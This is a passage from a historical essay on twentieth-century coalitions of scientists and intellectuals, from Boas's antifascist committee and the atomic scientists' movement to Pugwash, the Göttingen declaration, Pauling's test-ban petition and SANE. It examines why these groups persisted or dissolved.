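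Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, between the first talks and these votes. This greatly weakened antifascists' argument that working with Communists strengthened the opposition to Hitler. In January 1940 Dewey signed a petition calling for Boas's committee to close. The committee also lost the support of the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation that had given it $14,720 in 1939. Bullert thinks Boas's committee could probably have kept the money by conceding that the Soviet Union was totalitarian. He also lists Kuznick among the historians who held that Dewey and his allies had sabotaged a highly successful organisation.

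Boas and his executive committee meanwhile turned to other causes. They proposed a resolution against war that avoided mentioning fascism. They also defended teachers against the Rapp-Coudert Committee, a group of New York state legislators investigating communism in schools and colleges. Witnesses told the investigators that Moses Finkelstein, who ran Boas's committee as its executive secretary, was a Communist Party member. Boas denied it and said it would make no difference if it were true.

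After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the leaders of Boas's committee dropped their opposition to war and called for material aid to the Soviet Union. By October they were circulating a petition for the United States to enter the war. In 1942 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged subversion, listed the organisation as a communist front. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had been an active member, and the listing came up years later at his security clearance hearing.

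### Disagreement among scholars or party discipline

One explanation for much of this history is that the signatories shared an enemy but disagreed about the remedy. They could leave the remedy open while they were denouncing riots in Paris or the persecution of German scientists, but not once a government had to decide whether to form an alliance, send arms or fight. In the earlier rule for when a member leaves, the value of joint action per point of threat (*w*) is fixed, so a larger threat always favours staying. But *w* depends on what the joint action is. If a member with *w* = 0.5 faces a threat of 10, joint action is worth 5 to him. If the coalition then backs a military alliance that he expects to bring war closer, *w* might become −0.5. Joint action against the same threat would then be worth −5 to him, which favours leaving.

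The rival explanation is that Communist party discipline broke up both groups. Communists followed their party's line, which followed Soviet foreign policy, so they would leave a coalition or try to redirect it whenever Moscow's interests changed.

The first break in France fits this account well. The open quarrel began with the Franco-Soviet pact, and a year later Communists and their sympathisers walked out as a group, then returned as a group. Racine also describes how Communist sympathisers took control of the review *Europe* early in 1936 and pushed out its editor, Guéhenno. She thinks his disagreement with them over how to preserve peace certainly played a part.

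The dispute over pacifism was older than the pact. Two early supporters of the vigilance committee, Julien Benda and Félicien Challaye, had already taken opposing positions. In 1930 Benda had mocked the pacifists who wrote for *Europe* as sheep. In 1934 Challaye called for "a disarmed peace even in the face of Hitler". The pact made this argument harder to postpone.

Party discipline also does little to explain the divisions among those who stayed in 1936. Alain's circle refused all war, and another group combined pacifism with revolutionary politics. Rivet tried to keep the committee both pacifist and antifascist. In March 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Guéhenno and twelve other writers signed an appeal for national unity instigated by the communist writer Louis Aragon. Alain and Breton signed a counter-appeal, "Refusal to think in chorus". Guéhenno had sided with the pacifist majority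 two years earlier, but he now accepted that France could not keep giving in to Hitler to save the peace. He had little reason to do Aragon a favour after losing *Europe* to him and his allies, so the annexation probably influenced him more than Aragon did.

The departure of Rivet and Gérôme in October 1938 supports the same conclusion. Neither belonged to the communist group, and Gérôme had blamed the extreme pacifists, the communists' opponents. The French left was also divided at the time. The chapter on Munich in Guérin's memoir *Révolution manquée* (1963) includes a section on the quarrels that broke out in every party.

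The French case cannot show why the Communists wanted firmness towards Germany in 1936. The party line and the growing German threat both favoured it, so a Communist obeying orders would have acted the same way as one who had thought the matter through. The Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939 is a better test, because it changed the party line while Germany remained just as dangerous.

Boas's committee does badly on this test. Its leaders stopped talking about fascism after the Nazi-Soviet pact and started again when Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Independent judgement does not easily explain why they changed position twice in two years, both times in step with Soviet policy. There is some reason to think Boas opposed war sincerely. *Franz Boas* (Zumwalt 2022) recounts that he petitioned for peace during the First World War, and the American Communist Party did not yet exist when the United States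 entered that war. But he also wanted to arm the Spanish Republic, and his committee later campaigned for the United States to fight, so he does not look like a consistent pacifist.

Party discipline was much weaker outside the leadership. The executive approved the anti-war resolution by six votes to two, but the larger national committee passed it only narrowly, and the leaders dropped it. Many of the committee's members had joined to oppose fascism and presumably still wanted to.

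The committee could still attract signatures for other causes. In April 1941, 774 college administrators and 200 members of the clergy endorsed its statement on the rights of teachers. Bullert treats this response as a sign of how large the pro-Stalinist network was. It seems more likely that most signers simply agreed with the statement. They could support a teacher's right to hold political opinions without deciding what they thought of Stalin or whether the United States should go to war.

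## The atomic scientists' movement after 1945

Harold Urey, one of the first members of Boas's committee, worked on the atomic bomb during the war and afterwards helped lead a much larger movement of scientists. Its members wanted civilians to run atomic energy in the United States and an international authority to prevent a nuclear arms race. They got civilian control within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. By the spring of 1948 they had little hope of international control, and their movement was shrinking even though the danger of an arms race was growing.

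### Two texts from Chicago

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report for the Secretary of War. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics. They also argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning might destroy the trust such an agreement required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

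For readers who thought international control was hopeless, the committee also argued that the arms race would begin as soon as other governments knew that the bomb worked, so the United States could extend its lead by keeping them uncertain. On 21 June, however, the separate committee advising President Truman on the bomb reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using it. Manhattan Project officials inked out parts of every copy of the scientists' report.

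The petition that Szilard and 69 colleagues signed in July asked for less, since it allowed an attack if Japan rejected published surrender terms. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, did not send it to the War Secretary's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Groves's security rules also limited how many people could sign, because many of his workers did not know they were making a bomb. Those who signed took a risk. Officials later listed them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials drew up the lists to retaliate.

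Of the 75 people who put their names to the Franck Report or Szilard's petition, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed both. A later president of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the movement's main organisation, seems to have confused the two texts when he wrote in FAS's *President's Message* that seventy scientists had signed the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later regretted keeping the matter secret. In 1971 he wrote that he would have been right to tell the American public about the planned attack (Mian 2015, *Out of the nuclear shadow*).

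Several of the same people stayed active. The University of Chicago Library (2007) names eleven members of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, an association that formed after the bombings, and six of them had signed the petition or helped to write the report. David Hill, who signed the petition, and Donald Hughes, who sat on Franck's committee, each chaired the Federation in the 1950s. Library guides tend to name prominent members, so the share of ordinary members who had worked on the report or signed the petition may have been much lower.

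### A bill to oppose

According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis on the movement, scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos founded associations soon after the bombings. The War Department asked them to say as little as possible, and for two months they complied. In October 1945, Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted to govern atomic energy. The bill would have let military officers run a new agency with wide powers over research, and people who broke the agency's secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. It made no allowance for a future international agreement.

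The scientists' reactions differed from site to site. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had worked under tight secrecy, were the most hostile to the bill. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer had let his scientific staff discuss their work with one another, and many trusted his assurance that he was trying to improve the bill. On 16 October the Los Alamos physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote to the Chicago group that his colleagues had not yet agreed on a position. According to *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), scientists at all four of the Manhattan Project's main sites had decided before November to send representatives to the capital.

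Those representatives founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Sources give different founding dates because they count different steps. FAS Public Interest Report's *Federation Celebrates Its 50th Anniversary!* (1995) gives both 22 and 31 October 1945; FAS's *Our History* gives November; and an archive catalogue entry, SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists* (2016), gives 1946. Jeremy Stone, who later ran FAS, told Spencer (1995), in *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*, that the founders chose "American" because it kept the initials and let in more scientists.

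The founders were young, and only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who all advised the government directly, stayed outside the movement. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had even sent a telegram endorsing the May-Johnson bill. The younger scientists could not count on their former superiors to speak for them, which gave them a reason to organise.

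The representatives met senators three times a week and taught them the basics of atomic physics. The bill's supporters collected signatures too, and about two hundred people in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter supporting it as "private citizens". The movement's members, by contrast, deliberately spoke as scientists. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, and the Senate never debated the bill.

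In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative bill that put a full-time civilian commission in charge, had milder secrecy rules, and let any later international agreement override its provisions. The Federation's witness told senators that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported McMahon's bill. On 16 February 1946, news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring, and letters to Congress in support of the bill dwindled almost overnight. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with access to everything the commission did. A Chicago chemist, Thorfin Hogness, won General Eisenhower's support and negotiated a weaker version of the board with Vandenberg. The movement's groups never formally approved this compromise but did not oppose it, though some thought Hogness could have got more.

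Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. The scientists had kept active-duty military officers off the new civilian commission but had lost much of what they wanted on openness. The law made atomic information secret unless the commission released it, and allowed the death penalty for deliberate leaks. In the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*, Briggle regards the civilian commission as a major success but cautions that the Federation's influence is hard to assess. The evidence for its influence is stronger on the May-Johnson bill, because Congress reopened hearings on that bill largely in response to scientists' protests.

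### No comparable way to win abroad

Most of the movement's members cared more about international control, but they had no clear way of getting it. Some advised the official committees and private groups that were drawing up plans. The American proposal began as a report that Oppenheimer helped draft, and Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations in June 1946. *President's Message* attributes the plan's failure to the Soviet Union's wish to have its own bomb before accepting a plan that might leave the United States with a monopoly. Mian partly blames the United States for refusing to give up that monopoly. The talks were deadlocked by the spring of 1948. Public pressure at home had helped to move Congress and the President, but it gave the scientists no influence over the Soviet government.

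The scientists' fund-raising body, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, did not survive the deadlock for long. It formed in spring 1946 to pay for public education, with Albert Einstein as chairman. Its other members included Szilard, Urey, the physicist Hans Bethe and the chemist Linus Pauling, who later organised a petition against nuclear testing. The committee's first appeal raised nearly $100,000. One of its leaflets listed six points "accepted by all atomic scientists", ending with the claim that the only solution was international control and an end to war.

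People with very different plans could accept that formula. By 1947 some members of the movement thought only a world government would work, while others wanted to be patient with the United Nations. Urey was considering a limited union of states for defence against totalitarian countries. In April 1948 only eight of the Emergency Committee's twelve members signed a statement urging more education and continued faith in the United Nations. The fund-raiser Harold Oram told the committee that it still had at least 15,000 financial supporters, but that he could not raise money without a clear position. The committee stopped its appeals that June and legally dissolved in September 1951.

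Like the members of the French vigilance committee, the Emergency Committee's members had agreed on the danger but left the remedy vague. While the United Nations was still negotiating, the committee could support the talks without deciding what should replace them, but once the talks failed, it had to choose. Drueding shows that the committee still had plenty of supporters when it stopped, so neither a fading threat nor a shortage of willing donors can explain why it did.

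### Counting the members

The Federation was $10,000 in debt by September 1946, yet its membership seems to have held up for longer than its finances. Stone, quoted by FAS, recalled that it had 1,000 members when he took charge in 1970 and was "very near death". The available figures count different groups of people:

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1945 | About 1,000 | Scientists who began to organise | FAS |
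| January 1946 | More than 1,500 | Manhattan Project staff said to support the McMahon bill | Drueding |
| Early post-war years | Roughly 3,000 | The whole scientists' movement | Briggle |
| 1948 | Nearly 2,500 | Federation members | FAS |
| 1970 | 1,000 | Federation members | FAS |
| About 2004 | More than 2,000 | Federation members, including non-scientists | Briggle |

If the figures for 1948 and 1970 are right, the Federation lost about 60 per cent of its members in 22 years. The number of local chapters fell even more sharply, from about thirty in the 1950s to two by 1970. Some ended without anyone deciding to close them. The Washington Association of Scientists, for example, was active into 1957, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) has no record that its members formally disbanded it.

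### Why the movement declined

The timing of the movement's decline suggests that partial victory contributed to it. Drueding dates the decline from the autumn of 1946, just after the McMahon Act became law. Members who wanted international control had not achieved it, but they no longer had a bill with a deadline or a short list of politicians to persuade. The Federation was also in debt, partly because the Emergency Committee, which had money, would have lost its tax exemption by giving any to an organisation that lobbied Congress. In December 1946 the Federation set up a separate educational body to receive such funds, but this body closed when the Emergency Committee's money ran out.

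The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, more than a year after the Emergency Committee had stopped its appeals, so the test cannot have started the decline. It confirmed the Franck committee's forecast that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and it meant that the arms race the scientists had hoped to prevent was under way.

Disagreement over the hydrogen bomb came later still, in 1949, when a government advisory committee that included Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended against building one. Edward Teller and Lawrence favored building it, and the government overruled the committee. *President's Message*, following a 1962 book by Robert Gilpin, treats this as the first major schism among the scientists. Their dispute made it harder for scientists to present a united position in Washington. But most of these men had not belonged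 to the movement in 1945, so the dispute is weak evidence about why local chapters lost their members.

Loyalty investigations began early enough to have contributed to the movement's decline from the start. In July 1946, with the McMahon bill still before the House, Representative J. Parnell Thomas accused scientists at Oak Ridge of subversion, partly because they favoured world government and wrote to people abroad. Higinbotham, then the Federation's chairman, began to look for communists among its members. Later that month the movement's educational arm, the National Committee on Atomic Information, dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. The official reason was that it needed a better-known director, but Drueding thinks the leaders clearly doubted Melcher's loyalty. Thirteen of the fourteen staff resigned. The physicist Edward Condon left the Emergency Committee a few days later, and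 in 1948 Thomas's committee publicly called him a weak link in atomic security.

In *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, the historian Jessica Wang treats this pressure as central to the movement's history. According to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of the book in Physics World, she argues that the Federation had succeeded because its members campaigned in public and claimed a right to be heard. Under suspicion, they turned to private negotiation for limited goals. This seemed at first to soften the investigations, but in the long run it deprived them of any significant influence on security policy.

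Wang drew on FBI files that she and others had obtained through Freedom of Information Act requests, and she later sent the files to the Federation. According to the Federation, they show that informants reported on its activities, and that the commander of the San Francisco branch of the Office of Naval Research sent a reluctant Navy scientist to join the local chapter. The FBI found no evidence that communists dominated the organisation, and unlike those of Boas's committee, its policies do not appear to have followed Moscow's. Innocence gave little protection, though, because a scientist could lose a security clearance, and with it a job, without learning why. In terms of the earlier rule for when a member leaves, membership had become riskier even as the threat grew.

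Fear explains the Federation's growing caution better than it explains the loss of members. The Federation still had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, two years after the accusations began. By 1949, however, members were criticizing one another for speaking outside their field. The Federation also responded to the investigations by making the defense of scientists' civil liberties one of its main activities in the 1950s.

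Many scientists were going back to ordinary research. In 1945 the associations could reach their members at the few large laboratories where they had worked during the war. The Franck Report had predicted that peace would scatter them among many colleges and research institutions. A physicist who moved to a university would have to keep up with the movement by post while starting a career and perhaps applying for government funding. Nobody seems to have counted how many members left for this reason, but the scientists' dispersal fits the slow disappearance of the chapters better than any single political event does.

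### What kept the Bulletin and the Federation going

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. The Emergency Committee helped to pay for it, and the committee's final appeal in 1948 covered its commitments to the magazine. The committee then asked its supporters to back the *Bulletin* instead, so the magazine gained some goodwill as well as money. An appeal accompanying a book review by Wittner (1999) still describes the magazine as an independent non-profit organisation that depends on its readers. A magazine also needs less agreement than a campaign, because its contributors can argue about world government for years as long as it has editors and enough paying readers.

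The Federation survived the 1950s and 1960s but was nearly dormant. By 1969 it had a budget of about $7,000 and a mostly volunteer staff. A few founders kept returning as chairman. Higinbotham served in 1946, 1951 and 1966, and Robert Wilson in 1947 and 1964. In her history of the movement, quoted by the FAS Public Interest Report, Alice Kimball Smith credits it with generating other projects, including the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons.

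Stone became the Federation's chief executive in 1970 and was its only employee for the next five years. He wrote a monthly newsletter and abolished the chapter system. The last two chapters, the Union of Concerned Scientists in Boston and the Southern California Federation of Scientists, became independent organisations. In 1971 the Federation founded a tax-deductible fund for research and education, alongside the membership body that lobbied. The fund dealt with the problem that had kept the Federation from getting the Emergency Committee's money in 1946.

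Membership grew by 450 per cent between 1970 and 1974, according to Briggle, which would mean it reached about 5,500 if Stone's starting figure of 1,000 is right. Stone deserves much of the credit, although some of the history of this period comes from his own recollections. But he took over when missile defence was dividing Washington, and an organisation with an established name and experience of arms control was well placed to attract members.

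The founders had made it easy for the Federation to take up other causes, since only one of the six aims in its constitution was specifically about atomic energy. Another was to study any scientific development that might endanger peace or human safety. In the 1970s Stone used rented mailing lists to ask 125,000 American scientists to join and to press their professional societies to defend persecuted colleagues. Some people inside the Federation doubted that this was its business. The Federation later worked on government secrecy, energy conservation and emerging diseases, and since 2018 it has also trained experts and other citizens to influence policy.

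Its sources of income changed as well. In 2004 members' dues provided $125,000 of its $3 million budget, or about 4 per cent. Foundations supplied roughly two-thirds of the money and government grants one-third. An organisation funded this way can survive its members' loss of interest, but it depends on its funders' continued support. In 1995 it was already asking for large gifts to support its staff between foundation grants.

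In 1995 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) brought some of the original scientists together again. Bethe, by then the senior living member of that generation, wrote a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop work on new nuclear weapons. According to FAS's *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), the Federation had not made such a call in fifty years. The letter's endorsers included Glenn Seaborg, who had sat on Franck's committee.

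Stone released Bethe's appeal at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima, where the Pugwash president, Joseph Rotblat, apologised for the atomic bombings and called them unjustified. Stone objected that most scholars disagreed. Bethe believed that the bombings had saved Japanese lives by ending the war sooner, but the Pugwash Council still endorsed his appeal.

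## Scientists against nuclear testing, 1955 to 1979

Between 1955 and 1958, scientists signed three well-known texts on nuclear weapons, two of which led to organisations that still exist. One was a manifesto with only eleven signatories, which led to the Pugwash conferences, where Jeremy Stone released Hans Bethe's appeal in 1995. The other was a declaration by West German physicists. The third text, a petition against nuclear testing for which the chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of names, left no organisation behind, but governments later granted much of what its signatories wanted.

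### Eleven signatures and a conference

In March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Mian, the fallout travelled a hundred miles and affected hundreds of Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. The philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke about the hydrogen bomb on BBC radio. He then consulted Albert Einstein and, according to The Caravan, sent a text based on his broadcast to scientists on both sides of the Cold War.

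The final version, reprinted in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), ends with a resolution urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. The signatories promised to try to say "no single word" that would appeal to one group rather than another. They included the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, and Americans such as Pauling and the geneticist Hermann Muller. Ten of the eleven had won or would later win a Nobel Prize.

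Joliot-Curie and Muller had reservations, which appear as notes to the text. Joliot-Curie wanted mankind to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which would presumably have left room for revolutions. Muller insisted that any reduction of armaments be balanced and cover all weapons. The notes allowed both men to sign without accepting every word, and readers could see where they differed from the others. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists had instead claimed that all atomic scientists accepted its six points, and its members' disagreements came out later.

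The manifesto also opened with a call for scientists to meet in a conference, which gave its signatories something to do next. The conference took two years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, offered to host it in Delhi in December 1956, but the organisers cancelled that meeting after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis offered to pay for a meeting in Monaco. In the end the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for one in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957.

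The plan for that conference could easily have failed, although Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* describes the manifesto as leading "directly" to it. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the delay to organisational and political difficulties, and names Russell, Joseph Rotblat and Cecil Powell as the people who worked on them. If these three British signatories had given up after Delhi, or if Eaton had not provided the money, historians might now remember the manifesto mainly as Einstein's last public act.

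Participants attended Pugwash meetings as individuals, not as government representatives. They could discuss arms control privately without first agreeing on a programme, so the conferences, like the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, needed less agreement than a campaign. Rotblat was still active in Pugwash forty years after signing the manifesto, and he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash still holds conferences. The manifesto also gave it no natural stopping point, since the goal was for governments to renounce war and they have not done so.

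### The Göttingen declaration

West German physicists made a narrower demand in April 1957. Some of them had already tried in private to talk the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, out of acquiring nuclear weapons for the new West German army. On 5 April the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, said publicly that tactical nuclear weapons were basically a further development of artillery. A week later, eighteen nuclear scientists replied in the daily newspapers, so they needed hardly any money to reach the public. *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, an account by the University of Göttingen, names Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker as the main author of their reply.

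In *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) asked the West German government to do without nuclear weapons and pledged that none of them would take part "in any way" in making, testing or using such weapons. They also promised to keep working on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Max Born was the only signatory who had also signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

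The eighteen already had strong ties to one another. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, reports that all but two had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, and many had examined or taught one another. In a summary of the book, Lorenz argues that moral responsibility was one motive among many and that some signatories had strategic aims in science policy. In 1955, some of the same scientists had issued a similar appeal from the island of Mainau, which attracted little attention. In 1957, they were contradicting a chancellor who faced an election in five months.

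Adenauer invited a delegation to his office. Five of the physicists came, but Werner Heisenberg refused. Two generals used a world map to explain the military problems that would follow if West Germany gave up nuclear weapons. The government's spokesman then produced a joint statement he had drafted beforehand. The physicists obtained some changes, but the final version left out their view that the country would protect itself best by renouncing nuclear weapons. It also presented their declaration as a message to every government in the world. Lorenz thinks the meeting was a trap.

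None of the five had renounced the declaration, but they had signed a statement that left out its main demand. A sign-on coalition is vulnerable to this because signing a text doesn't settle who may negotiate for the others or what they may concede. An organisation with rules could at least have required the delegation to consult the other thirteen.

The governing Christian Democrats also recruited a physicist, Pascual Jordan. He attacked the declaration in a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000, and the party gave him a promising place on its list of parliamentary candidates. Adenauer would have preferred Weizsäcker, but Weizsäcker turned down a party career out of concern for his credibility and his fellow signatories. In September the Christian Democrats won 50.2 per cent of the vote, against 31.8 per cent for the Social Democrats, who had campaigned against nuclear arms.

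The largest protests came the following year, in 1958, after 44 academics pressed the trade unions to join a campaign. The unions helped to found a committee called "Fight Atomic Death", and about 300,000 people attended its rallies at Easter and in the following weeks. The Social Democrats then decided that they would win more votes by accepting a Western defence based partly on nuclear weapons, while the union federation feared that its Christian wing would break away. When both withdrew their support, the campaign lost most of its organisers. The Wisconsin labour and environmental network also suffered when union support declined. Some disappointed supporters of Fight Atomic Death started annual Easter marches instead, which grew from a few thousand people to 100,000 by 1964.

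Several of the eighteen helped found the Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler (VDW), or Federation of German Scientists, in West Berlin in 1959. According to its own history, its aims included making scientists more aware of their responsibility for the effects of their work, studying the problems that technology creates, and defending free research. These aims did not depend on what happened to the West German army, so the organisation could take up other subjects. It now works mainly on peace, climate, biodiversity and economics.

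The Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler has also returned to its original subject. Its *Die Verantwortung der Wissenschaft* (2024) is a letter from a group of academics to the German parliament and government, written because politicians were again debating German or European nuclear weapons. It begins by recalling Adenauer's remark about artillery. In the accompanying press release, the organisation counts the declaration of 1957 among the statements it has made "since its founding" in 1959. The chronology is wrong, but it shows how closely the organisation identifies with the eighteen signatories of that declaration.

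The declaration's success is disputed. *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft press release for the fiftieth anniversary, credits the debate that followed with doing much to keep Germany from becoming a nuclear power. Lorenz considers such claims clearly exaggerated and doubts that the declaration influenced government policy for more than a few months. The election result and the government's continued interest in nuclear arms support his view. West Germany never built a bomb, so the signatories never had to act on their promise to refuse the work.

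### Pauling's petition

Pauling had belonged to the Emergency Committee and signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. In May 1957 he drafted an appeal with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, another former member of the committee. They asked for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs, as a first step towards wider disarmament. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. Pauling then sought support abroad, and in January 1958 he presented the names of more than 9,000 scientists to the United Nations.

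Linus Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, ran the petition largely from home with the help of volunteers. By his account, it cost a few hundred dollars. At that cost, they did not have to find regular donors or hire staff, who might have wanted to continue the work after the signatures were collected.

In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped collect signatures. He refused because he feared reprisals against them. These volunteers had already done more than sign, so they were the obvious recruits for a permanent group. But a public organisation would have exposed them to the investigators, which may have given Pauling good reason not to start one.

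Pauling continued to campaign as an individual. In April 1962 he protested outside the White House on two consecutive days, then went inside for President Kennedy's dinner for 49 Nobel laureates. In 1963 he received the Nobel Peace Prize for his contribution to the test-ban treaty. Other opponents of testing could join existing organisations, which made a separate body for the petition's signatories less necessary.

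### A treaty that ended the fallout and little else

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on it in the summer of 1963, and the US Senate approved it on 24 September. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, but among the parties the treaty ended the tests that had caused most of the public alarm.

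The 1963 test ban treaty did not stop underground testing. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, found that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Some involved weapons fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both superpowers continued to build and improve their arsenals, and new American missiles could carry up to sixteen warheads, each aimed at a different target. In 1975, the physicist Bernard Feld said the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

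How far the threat had receded therefore depends on whether one means fallout or nuclear war. The treaty was a large success for someone who had signed Pauling's petition because of radioactive fallout, but someone who wanted to end all testing or prevent nuclear war had gained much less. Boyer concedes that the danger of war may also have diminished for a time, because relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Larger arsenals do not necessarily make war more likely in any given year.

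Americans soon paid much less attention to nuclear weapons. In 1959, 64 per cent named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. In a 1969 poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. Magazine articles on nuclear weapons became much rarer after 1963. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded.

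The poll figures overstate the fall in concern if one reads them as a single series. The 1959 category covered war in general, while the 1969 poll counted Vietnam separately. Respondents were also ranking problems, so nuclear war could rank lower because another problem had become more urgent, even if people feared it as much as before. But the decline in articles and the collapse of the students' group suggest that people were reading and doing less about nuclear war.

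### Why the public lost interest

Boyer first considers two common explanations for why concern was high in 1960 and low in 1970. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings because they cannot bear to think about annihilation. Other writers blamed the influence of the armed forces and weapons manufacturers. Boyer accepts that both mattered but points out that they were present throughout the nuclear age, so neither explains the change.

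He proposes five causes more specific to the period. His dates let readers check which of them came early enough to explain the students' empty convention in the spring of 1964.

| Cause | When it became important | Could it explain the decline by spring 1964? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties and better relations made war seem less likely | From 1963 | Yes |
| Testing moved underground and the weapons became harder to picture | From 1963 | Yes |
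| Hopes for nuclear power made the atom seem benign | Mid-1960s onwards | Hardly |
| Experts dominated nuclear strategy, and the theory of deterrence offered reassurance | During the 1960s; the government publicised deterrence most in 1967 | Only in small part |
| The Vietnam War and a new student left drew activists away | Mainly from 1965, earlier on some campuses | In part |

The treaty and the end of visible testing best fit the timing of the drop in public attention. In January 1964, more than a year before the major escalation in Vietnam, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* editor Eugene Rabinowitch wrote that the treaty, the calmer situation over Cuba and signs of better relations with Moscow had already turned public attention elsewhere. The other causes may explain why attention stayed low for so long.

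Vietnam was already drawing some activists away in 1963. Students for Peace and Disarmament, at the University of Wisconsin, had opposed nuclear testing since 1962, but dropped the subject that autumn to organise a rally about Vietnam. Its members had changed causes rather than become apathetic. Boyer acknowledges that other historians, including Lawrence Wittner, put more emphasis on the peace movement's continuity in these years. Both views can be right under the definition of lasting used here, because many activists kept working together while their coalition against nuclear weapons disappeared.

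The West German Easter marches were still growing in 1964. The 1963 test ban treaty dealt with fallout from the superpowers' tests but not with the nuclear weapons stationed in West Germany, which may be why people there kept marching. In Britain, by contrast, protests against the Vietnam War had overshadowed the nuclear disarmament movement by the mid-1960s.

### SANE loses its subject

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, was the most important American group in the campaign for a test ban. Veteran peace activists planned it in 1957 and persuaded the magazine editor Norman Cousins and the Quaker Clarence Pickett to lead it. SANE relied on famous sponsors and newspaper advertisements, one of which showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. By the summer of 1958 it had about 25,000 members. Speakers at its non-partisan rally at Madison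 Square Garden in May 1960 ranged from Alfred Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate, to the socialist Norman Thomas.

SANE's first serious split came over communism, while public fear of nuclear weapons was still high. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd claimed that communists had infiltrated the group. The board barred communists from membership, revoked the charter of the Greater New York committee and described SANE as a "deliberately autocratic organization". Pauling and several other directors resigned, and the student branch broke away. Boas's committee had lost support for the opposite reason, its refusal to exclude communists.

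The split also shaped what happened after the treaty. Many students had already tired of SANE's reliance on prominent adults and preferred marches and mass meetings. In February 1962 about 5,000 students went to Washington to lobby and demonstrate against nuclear arms. One of the organisers, Todd Gitlin, became president the following year of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical organisation that admitted communists and concentrated on poverty, civil rights and later Vietnam. Its leaders saw little need to campaign about nuclear war because they believed the country's officials were rational enough to avoid it.

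SANE's own agenda changed more slowly. At a board meeting in July 1966, item 9 covered nuclear tests, disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the other items were about Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that Vietnam had to take priority until the war ended. SANE's executive director, Donald Keys, wrote that the group would much rather work on disarmament but had no real choice.

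SANE members who opposed the war disagreed about how to oppose it and with whom. Spock, by then co-chairman, and some other leaders moved SANE closer to the radical wing of the antiwar movement. Keys and Cousins resigned after a conference of radical groups in Chicago in September 1967, and Spock left soon after. In 1969 SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Some of its former supporters founded the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility to do what they thought SANE should have been doing, but the committee did not last long.

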